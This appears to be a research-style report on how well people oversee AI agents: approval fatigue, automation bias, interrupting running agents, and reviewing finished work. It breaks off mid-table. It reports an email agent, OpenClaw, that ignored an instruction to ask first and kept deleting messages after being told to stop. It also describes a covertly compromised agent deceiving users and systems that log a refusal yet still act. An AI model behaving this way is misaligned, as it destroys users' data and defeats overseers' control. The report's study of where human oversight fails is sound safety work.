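In 2005 Wolfe and co-authors had people search pictures for a target that was only sometimes there. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this tendency to miss rare targets more often the prevalence effect.

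Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic, but six radiologists who later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, missed only 12%. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

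Missing rare targets can be a reasonable policy for a reviewer. Let p be the share of actions that are harmful, and let Λ be how many times likelier the evidence in the prompt is if the action is harmful than if it is safe. To keep the average cost of errors as low as possible, the reviewer should refuse when

Λ > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a wrong refusal)/(cost of a miss)

If approving a harmful action is as bad as blocking a safe one, the reviewer should block an action when the evidence is at least as likely to come from a harmful action as from a safe one, provided half of all actions are harmful. If only 1% are harmful, the evidence should be at least 99 times as likely to come from a harmful action. In a textbook model where the evidence for safe and harmful actions forms two bell curves two standard deviations apart, the reviewer misses 16% of harmful actions in the first case and 90% in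 the second, with the same ability to tell the two kinds apart.

The harm from a miss can offset the rarity of dangerous actions. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the bar for refusing when 1% of actions are dangerous comes back down to 1. Anthropic's testers lost nothing by a miss, while a refusal held up their work, so under the formula they should approve nearly everything. A miss is far worse for the shop's clerk, but only if the shop penalizes misses as severely as delays. Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent's user usually has to pursue a goal and oversee the agent at the same time, and pursuing the goal gives the user a reason to approve.

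Some misses are lapses of attention rather than decisions. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that searchers disengage more often when targets are rare. Reviewing an approval prompt also differs from searching a picture, because a person can look straight at a dangerous command and not understand it.

A second mechanism is habituation, in which people respond less to something as it keeps recurring. This is the mechanism closest to what people usually mean by approval fatigue. Hospitals have decades of experience with it, because prescribing software warns doctors about risky drug combinations. Doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 such warnings, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Many of the warnings were probably unhelpful, so overriding them was often right, but the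 habit can lead doctors to override a warning that matters.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied what makes clinicians less likely to accept reminders about recommended care. They used the records of 112 clinicians, who had received about 1.3 million of these reminders. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, which implies that two more would roughly halve it. It also fell by 10% for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

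But newly introduced reminders did not lose their effect from month to month, as would be expected if people simply grew numb to them. An earlier study cited by Ancker and colleagues did find such a decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Clinicians who received more reminders may also have differed in other ways. The results suggest that a shop should first remove prompts that repeat a question the clerk has already answered.

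Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong, can affect even the first prompt of the day. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right, but 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated, and a real product may err less often or in more obvious ways.

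An approval prompt encourages the same bias because the agent has already proposed an answer. People who have delegated a task also seem slow to suspect the agent. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. Experts were more easily deceived than other participants in some tasks, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output.

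### Fewer prompts, with more in them

People who see fewer approval prompts don't necessarily judge the remaining ones more carefully. In Yan's experiment, one group approved or refused all 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten, which included all seven that went beyond the task. This group blocked 53.9% of those seven. A third group wrote its own standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Its members saw 10.9 prompts on average, and only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task were stopped.

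The rules did little because people put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. People spent only about two minutes making decisions over the whole day, too little for much fatigue to build up, and some of the third group joined later without random assignment. Still, the second group saw mostly overreaching actions and approved nearly half of them, so showing people a higher share of bad requests isn't enough either.

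The content of the approval prompt seems to matter more. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor report.csv. The recipient and the tool are permitted, but the file contains raw invoices. Hossain and colleagues tested four screens, each with 20 people, on cases like this and on simpler ones.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
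|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The last screen added a sentence saying that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. After adjustment, the added sentence reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests both with and without the added sentence.

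Better prompts also take longer to answer. At the median times, 100 short prompts take 27 minutes and 100 of the fullest ones take 55 minutes. A shop has time for the fuller prompts only if it asks less often, which is the stronger argument for removing routine prompts. For example, it could let the agent read the order database without approval and have the clerk review the edits.

Approving a plan or a batch of actions is another way to save time. A clerk could approve refunds of up to $60 for each of 30 listed customers, and the harness would send anything outside the list or above the limit back to her. She makes one decision instead of 30, so she has good reason to read the request carefully. But one mistake in the list can affect all 30 refunds, and approving a plan gives no protection unless software keeps the agent within it. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced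 developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

### Friction for grave actions

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though it has made the checker the default. Deliberately slowing the reviewer down makes sense for such actions. Cognitive forcing does this by making people think before they can accept a machine's answer. In its strictest form, they must commit to their own judgement first.

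*To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports a test in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time. Forcing reduced this to 48% and raised correct answers from 8% to 27%. People with no AI got 49% right on the same pictures, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Across all the pictures, including those where the AI was right, people with AI did about equally well with or without forcing. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly.

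People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62, compared with 3.78), though the second difference could be chance. The people who liked and trusted a system most tended to do worst when it was wrong, which is more worrying for a company that designs by user satisfaction.

Questions meant to make reviewers think harder about an agent's plan have had less success. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained errors. One group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to say what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions. The assumptions group accepted fewer faulty drafts than the changed-step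 group, but not significantly fewer than the group with no questions. Participants found the questions about changed steps more helpful.

When Wolfe and co-authors made searchers wait before answering, the prevalence effect persisted. A delay may help only if people use it to form their own view. Asking the supervisor to type how many orders she expects to change would work this way if the harness hid the agent's command until she had answered. But if the harness asked clerks for a prediction before every $60 refund, they would soon type one without thinking.

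Adding reviewers helps less than one might hope, because the rarity of dangerous actions makes each reviewer more likely to miss them. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), individuals missed more than half of the targets when 10% of cases contained one, and combining their judgements did not reduce the misses. If three reviewers each independently miss 60% of dangerous actions, a majority vote misses 65%. Letting any one reviewer block an action reduces that to 22%, but more safe actions are wrongly refused.

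In visual search, the best-supported remedy is to make targets less rare by planting some. Airports already project fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage and tell the screener afterwards. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed 50 planted targets with feedback into 250 ordinary searches, 10% of which contained a target. People then found more of the real targets without more false alarms. Earlier bursts of frequent targets had also worked, but increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

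A shop could also plant fake dangerous commands that never run, much as Anthropic's experiment did, and measure how many its clerks catch. Nobody has shown that this improves approval decisions, and it would add a lot of work at the rate Becker used, one planted target in every six searches. Planting also mainly helped people find targets that looked like the planted ones, so clerks who practise on fake mass deletions may get better at spotting those without getting better at noticing that a customer list is being sent to a stranger.

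## Can people watch a running agent and step in in time?

People can intervene in time when the harm from an agent's mistake builds up slowly and the stop control works immediately, but not when a single action does lasting damage within seconds. Usage data show that people interrupt running agents, but don't show how often this prevents harm.

### The timing condition

To stop a mistake, a person has to notice it, understand it, decide what to do and make the agent stop. Counting from the moment the mistake begins, the person is in time if

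t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(stop) < t(harm)

where t(harm) is the time until the damage can no longer be undone at a reasonable cost.

Suppose the shop's agent wrongly marks 1,500 orders as lost at 4 p.m., and the program that refunds lost orders runs at 7 p.m. A clerk checks the agent's edits once an hour, so she notices the error within 60 minutes. She then needs 10 minutes to understand the problem, 5 to decide what to do, and 15 to stop the agent and restore the orders. This takes at most 90 of the 180 minutes she has. The total includes the time to restore the orders because the refund program would still act on the wrong entries after the agent had stopped.

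Now suppose the agent pays refunds directly, misreads the policy and sends out a wrong refund every three seconds while the clerk watches live. She takes 10 seconds to notice, 20 to understand, 5 to decide and 2 to press stop, or 37 seconds in all. The first payment goes out almost at once, so she fails the condition, and the agent pays about 12 refunds of $60, or $720, before it stops. When a mistake repeats like this, the loss is roughly the rate of damage multiplied by the response time. With hourly checks, the same fault could cost $72,000.

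Lengthening t(harm) is usually easier than speeding up the clerk. If the payment service held each refund for ten minutes, she could cancel all 12. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen and colleagues recommend that agents prefer reversible actions, such as writing drafts or moving files to a recycle bin. An enforced pause before each payment would remove the time pressure, but it would also add prompts and increase approval fatigue.

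She can also save time by pausing the agent as soon as something looks odd, before she understands the problem. She then needs only 12 seconds, and the shop loses about four refunds instead of 12. This works only if pausing causes little disruption, since many of her suspicions will be wrong.

### Interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models. For the coding agent Claude Code, it measured the length of turns, which run from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes by early January, up from under 25 minutes in late September. A user who looks away for a minute can miss a typical turn entirely, and few users are likely to watch the longest turns from start to finish.

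New users automatically approved every action in about 20% of Claude Code sessions, and by 750 sessions, users did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic also had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by cause. These were the most common causes.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
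|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to do the next step | 7% |
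| To get approval before acting | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments.

Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approvals and interruptions as a shift in strategy, in which experienced users stop approving every step and actively monitor the agent instead. This is plausible, because someone who approves each action can object at the prompt and has less need to interrupt. Anthropic also offers other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more of their input, and the product's default settings steered new users toward approving each action. People who stay for 750 sessions may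 also have differed from other users at the start.

The Decoder, a technology news site, interpreted the same figures to mean that experienced users don't intervene much more often. These users let about 91% of turns run without interruption, which could mean that they watched closely and saw good work, or that they weren't watching. If the reasons in the table apply equally to them, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in only about 3% of turns. Noticing that an agent is stuck takes little understanding of its work. Preventing harm isn't among the five most common reasons for interrupting, although some of the corrections may have prevented it. The study didn't count the harmful actions that users missed, so it can't show what share they stopped.

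Interviews suggest that people do actively monitor agents, but not consistently. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* watched more or less closely depending on risk, complexity, trust and time pressure. Several often skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because there was too much of it or it took too long to read.

Anthropic's data on other companies' agents are harder to interpret. Among nearly a million tool calls, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of those for the simplest goals and 67% of those for complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the calls looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions that a person would have had to stop beforehand.

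The study covers one company's models, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can test work before releasing it. It also ends in early 2026, before Anthropic made its automated checker the default for most subscribers. Anthropic says this change lets the agent work alone for longer at a time, so the balance between approvals and interruptions has probably shifted.

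### Fewer mistakes or better corrections

An oversight arrangement can reduce harm by making an agent's mistakes rarer or by helping people correct them. If the agent does something problematic in a share e of tasks, and people correct a share s of those, the share of tasks with uncorrected problems is

e × (1 − s)

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents took problematic actions and how well people corrected them. They had 48 people use agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how people delegated the work and how closely they stayed engaged. The choice of strategy affected how often problematic actions occurred more reliably than how well people corrected them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people did not become correspondingly better at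 correcting such actions once they were visible.

A plan could still help even if people corrected the same share of problems as before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that problems arise in 40% of tasks (e) and people correct 30% of those problems (s), which leaves problems in 28% of tasks. A plan that halved e would cut this to 14%. Without the plan, people would have to correct 65% of the problems to get the same result.

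The participants needed more than the controls to intervene well. Whether they intervened also depended on whether they recognised that a risky moment called for their judgement. No strategy came out best on every subjective measure. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) already put much of their effort into lowering e, by configuring the agent before they write a prompt and revising its plan before it starts.

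### When people step in

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CowCorpus, a dataset of recordings of 20 people who each did 20 web tasks with an agent in their browser. The participants could pause the agent or take over at any step.

Participants stepped in to fix errors, for example when the agent clicked the wrong item or repeated a useless action. They also intervened when the agent went against a preference they hadn't stated, such as a brand of toothpaste, and when it couldn't handle part of a website. The researchers sorted the participants into four groups by how often and how late they intervened, how much of the work they did, and whether they handed it back to the agent.

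| Group | Interventions | Timing | Returns the work to the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Very few | No clear pattern | Rarely needs to |
| Takeover | Few | Late | Seldom |
| Hands-on | Many | Fairly late | Sometimes |
| Collaborative | Selective | Earlier | Usually |

Stepping in late does little harm when the agent is searching for a used car, but it is useless if the agent sent the wrong email at the second step. The four groups are based on 20 people, so they describe these participants better than they describe users in general.

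Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict the steps at which a person would intervene, so that an agent could ask at those steps. Their best model predicted correctly at 85.3% of steps. A program that always predicted "no intervention" would score the same, because people left the agent alone at 85.3% of the steps in the test.

A better measure gives credit for finding the right moment and deducts for earlier false alarms. On this scale from 0 to 1, the trained model scored 0.303, an untrained Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.293, and asking at every step scored 0.151. These models are older, but 0.303 is too low to rely on for stopping harm.

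When the researchers built the predictions into a working agent, 16 people rated it 36.8% higher on average than earlier participants had rated the original. The ratings covered factors such as effort and sense of control, but not how many errors people caught. A model trained on people's interventions also learns when they do step in rather than when they should, so it misses the kinds of problems they miss.

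### Watching an agent on deceptive pages

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 16 mock websites, each with one deceptive design, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the visitor's data. Twenty-two people did the tasks on eight of the sites alone and oversaw OpenAI's agent Operator on the other eight. They watched a recording of the agent, which they could pause. Letting it play on counted as approval, and skipping ahead counted as an objection.

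In ten tasks, people avoided the deception more often when overseeing the agent than when working alone. They avoided it equally often in four and less often in two. Some of the improvement came from Operator itself. When the researchers tested it without a human, it avoided the deception in 11 tasks and stopped to ask for confirmation in the other five. The people overseeing it did worst on those five tasks.

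| Deceptive design | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Setting chosen in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Each percentage comes from about 11 people, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, an agent's asking at the right moment helps little if the person gives the wrong answer.

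Overseeing the agent also narrowed people's attention. Participants said they hadn't noticed a deceptive design in 66% of cases when overseeing the agent, compared with 59% when working alone. Some looked only at the product the agent had picked. Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and often missed an action as a result. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

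Many people avoided the deception without recognising it, by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected. This had no downside for them in the experiment, but shop clerks who did the same would abandon a lot of legitimate orders. The recording also removed most of the time pressure, since a live agent keeps working while its overseer thinks.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people struggle to supervise machines that usually work. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch for faults and then call an expert or take over. The automation tends to fail in unusual situations, which need the most skill, but the operator gets less practice as the automation improves.

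The operator also loses track of the current situation. People who control a plant by hand build up a picture of what it is doing and what it will do next. Some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form that picture. An operator who has to take over at once must act on very little information.

Monitoring an agent doesn't reliably keep a person's understanding of its work up to date. Bainbridge, drawing on vigilance experiments from 1950, says that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it (quoted in the commentary *Ironies of automation*, 2020). By that estimate, a person would struggle to watch the longest turns in Claude Code from beginning to end.

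Researchers now call this picture situation awareness, which includes seeing what is happening, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. A clerk may see that the agent is editing orders but not understand that it is selecting them by date alone. Or the clerk may understand that and still not foresee this evening's refunds. In the timing condition, poor situation awareness mostly lengthens t(notice) and t(understand).

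Mitchell and colleagues argue that Bainbridge's irony applies to AI agents. An overseer may have to follow an agent's plan, reasoning, tool calls and messages to other agents, all of which can appear faster than anyone can read. They also cite early reports of developers who become "cognitively distant" from code they must review and then struggle to fix even simple faults. Much of the evidence on lost awareness comes from older kinds of automation, so the size of the effect for agents is uncertain.

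Unlike aircraft and chemical plants, many agents can be paused safely. A pilot has to keep the plane flying while investigating a problem, but a clerk can stop an agent and spend half an hour reading its record.

### What driving research measures

Driving researchers have timed how quickly people take over from automation. A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and co-authors found an average takeover time of just under three seconds. Urgency makes people faster. In a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 people took over without any emergency, and their times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

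Drivers can also take back the wheel faster than they can regain proper control. In a 2014 simulator study, Merat and co-authors found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

UN Regulation 157, which sets rules for cars that can keep their lane without the driver steering, doesn't rely on every driver responding in time to a request to take over. The car has to keep driving after the request, and if the driver doesn't respond, it must normally wait at least ten seconds from the request before beginning a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings it to a stop. Ten seconds is more than three times the average in the meta-analysis, but less than the slowest drivers in the unhurried study needed.

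A person called to step in will usually need longer than a driver, who only has to look up to see the road. They must find the case, read what the agent has done and work out what it was trying to do. The harness should therefore have its own version of the manoeuvre, putting the agent into a safe state if nobody responds. For refunds, that means the agent stops paying. For a job that moves records between tables, it may mean finishing the current order and then waiting.

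### How many agents can one person supervise?

In the early 2000s, the robotics researchers Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed an estimate of how many robots one person can handle, called fan-out. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to get it going again. Then

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

If each of the shop's agents can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of a clerk's time, one clerk can oversee 20/4 + 1 = 6 agents. While one agent works for 20 minutes, the clerk can attend to the five others for 4 minutes each.

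This works only if the agents take turns. In practice, two may need the clerk at once, and one has to wait. If both times follow exponential distributions, with many short times and a few long ones, standard queueing theory gives the average wait.

| Agents per clerk | Share of time the clerk is busy | Average wait for the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 1.5 minutes |
| 4 | 60% | 2.6 minutes |
| 5 | 72% | 4.0 minutes |
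| 6 | 81% | 5.7 minutes |

Waiting only delays the work if the agents pause, but if an agent keeps going while making a mistake, the wait counts against t(harm). With six agents per clerk, the average wait alone would use up the time available to stop a mistake that does its damage in five minutes. To keep the average wait below two minutes, a shop should give each clerk three agents.

A shared fault makes the queue much worse. If all six agents need help at once, the last one waits about 20 minutes. Switching between cases also takes time. If the clerk needs two extra minutes to remember what each agent was doing, interaction time (IT) rises to 6 minutes and the fan-out falls to 4.3, even without counting time spent in the queue.

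The estimate also assumes that the clerk knows when an agent's neglect time is over. A robot that needs help may stand still, but an AI agent can keep working on the wrong orders and look busy. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) therefore treats oversight of many agents as a problem of allocating attention, with clear rules for when an agent must pause and ask. It makes sense for the clerk to go first to the agent that could do the most damage.

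### The OpenClaw incident

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, let an agent called OpenClaw manage her email and told it to ask before acting. According to the Fortune article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), the agent had worked in a test inbox for weeks, but in her real inbox it lost that instruction and began deleting messages. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini computer that hosted it.

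Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent lost the instruction when its context filled up and the software compressed the earlier messages. Fortune (2026) later reported that the test had used only a small list of emails. Weeks of good results on such a list were therefore poor evidence of how the agent would behave once its context filled up.

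The reports trace back to Yue's own posts and screenshots, and they disagree about the damage. Goldman writes that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, Windows Central says it deleted a large part, and the AI Incident Database says it tried to delete emails. PC Gamer raises the possibility that the incident wasn't real. But the accounts agree that she told the agent to stop and it carried on.

Yue noticed the problem and understood it while there were still emails to save, so her difficulty was t(stop). PC Gamer reports that she first tried "do not do that", then other wordings, but never "stop" on its own. Someone replied to her post that "stop" alone would have ended the run. OpenClaw's documentation lists about 20 English phrases that abort a task when the user sends one as a separate message. The list includes "do not do that", so either the developers added that phrase later or it didn't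 work for her.

A stop command that relies on the model to obey it is as unreliable as any other written instruction, and the model may not read it until after the next action. A list of stop phrases that the harness recognises is better, but a frightened person may type something that isn't on it. A stop button doesn't depend on wording, but it has to act on the harness directly and work from whatever device the person has at hand.

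Yue finally ended the run by killing the processes on the Mac mini. That prevents new commands, but it may not cancel a bulk deletion that the mail server has already accepted. A separate control at the mail service could revoke the agent's access to the inbox even if the harness had frozen. The service could also let the agent move messages to a recycle bin but not delete them permanently, which would give its owner days to respond instead of seconds.

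*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) says that oversight during a run requires, among other things, that an attempt to stop the agent actually stops it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking this in the record of executed actions, because a system can log a refusal and still carry out the action. The shop could rehearse by starting a long, harmless job on a copy of its database and having a clerk press stop on the phone she would use at home. If the last edit arrives 40 seconds after she presses it, then t(stop) is at least 40 seconds, and the agent that pays a refund every three seconds would pay 13 more before stopping.

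## Can people find the errors in work an agent has finished?

People find some of the errors, but they often miss those that no failed test or error message points to, and they tend to be confident even when they have missed errors. In one experiment, programmers fixed 39% of the hidden defects in an agent's code. A clearer record of the agent's steps can save reviewers time, but evidence is mixed on whether it helps them catch more errors.

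As agents run for longer, people more often return only when the work is finished. Suppose the shop's agent spends the night matching March's refunds to bank payments. In the morning, the manager finds a one-page report and a record of 900 tool calls. Reading the record at ten seconds a call would take her two and a half hours, so she will probably read the report, look at a few of the calls and decide whether to send the report to the accountant.

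### Hidden defects in an agent's code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 programmers to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed the supplied checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it was wrong but passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality, and participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

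Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were barely more confident when they had fixed it, so a company couldn't use its reviewers' confidence to decide which results to check again.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

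Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to whether people found the defects. The study didn't test why, but people usually had to work out which requirement the code might break and then check for that. This is a programming skill, and people who delegate a lot of programming may get little practice at it. They may also get little feedback, since someone who misses a silent defect often never finds out. With 36 participants, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

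The table shows how far participants got with the 71 silent defects.

| Step | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| The agent's code contained a silent defect | 71 |
| The participant did more than run the supplied checks | 65 |
| The participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

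Participants fixed two more defects without such a targeted check. The biggest drop was from checking at all to checking something relevant. In 23 tasks, people did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code.

In one task, the agent's code for adding up members' charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund defect, but only one fixed code that wrongly merged back-to-back classes into a single booking. A second reviewer would help less with the harder defect. If two people worked independently at these rates, the chance that at least one would fix the defect would rise from 75% to 94% for the refunds, but only from 8% to 16% for the classes.

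People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time presumably went into the fix. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were a better sign of whether they had fixed the defect than their confidence was, at least when compared with the same person's other ratings. Of the sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed. A manager might therefore learn more by asking "Did you check this as carefully as usual?" than "Are you sure?"

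After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. In the second round they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28% in the first, though practice may explain part of the gain. Their checks were more often relevant and they interpreted the results better, but they didn't check more often and their confidence hardly changed.

A third of the tasks in this experiment had silent defects. If such defects are rarer in real work, the prevalence effect would lead people to miss a larger share of them. The stakes were also low, and one participant reported putting in less effort for that reason. But developers who know their own project may think of better tests.

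### Attention after a visible failure

An obvious failure may make people check the next result more carefully, but perhaps not the one after that. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct result came in between.

The first figure comes from only 12 people and the second from only six. A result from just 11 tasks is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 40%. The difference remained after adjustment for task difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive rather than conclusive. Overall, people did about equally well whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure.

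If the effect is real, it's a problem for anyone who reviews a reliable agent, because most silent defects would come after a run of correct results, when the reviewer has had no recent reason to be suspicious. The shop could require a closer review of the next few results after any visible failure, but it would still need random checks during periods without visible failures.

### How developers review in practice

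The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* described four forms of oversight: configuring the agent and agreeing on a plan before the run, monitoring the agent as it ran, and reviewing its output afterward. They rarely monitored the agent, and they discussed review most.

One review is often not enough. When a developer asks for a fix, the agent may also change other parts of the code, so the developer has to review all the code again. If a full review takes 20 minutes and the agent needs three rounds of fixes, the developer's four reviews take 80 minutes.

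The developers saved time with four shortcuts. For example, some judged the work by the agent's plan instead of the code, and some treated passed tests as proof that the code was right. One argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to read the code. That may be true, but every silent defect in *Looks Fine to Me* passed the supplied checks, and writing a test that would catch the defect was the difficult part.

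Others skimmed the output, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes for anything odd. The fourth shortcut was to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects, where the developer was least able to check it. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that it "looked legit". Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when the answers matched. But two agents can easily misread a vague prompt in the same way.

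Shortcuts in review can be sensible when little is at stake. One developer let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another read and approved every line of code that was part of a larger system. Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at one company. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when these developers mostly gave agents small tasks. Longer runs leave more to review and probably make shortcuts more tempting.

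### Redesigning the record

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies at Microsoft on how to present the record of an agent's work to a reviewer. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, whose ordinary record lists every step with summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and used that ordinary record. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed.

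The second study compared three summaries of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with statements linked to screenshots, and a "specification" listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each figure comes from about two dozen judgments, and each summary was tested on different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the gap. Participants spent about nine minutes on each wrong answer with the specification, seven with the flowchart and five with the text.

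People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because it can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that the agent misread the price there.

For the third study, the researchers added the specification to the full record. The new design marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the assumptions, and linked both to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half of them wrong. They used the old design for four answers and the new design for the other four.

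Each effect size in the table is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| | Old record | New record | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
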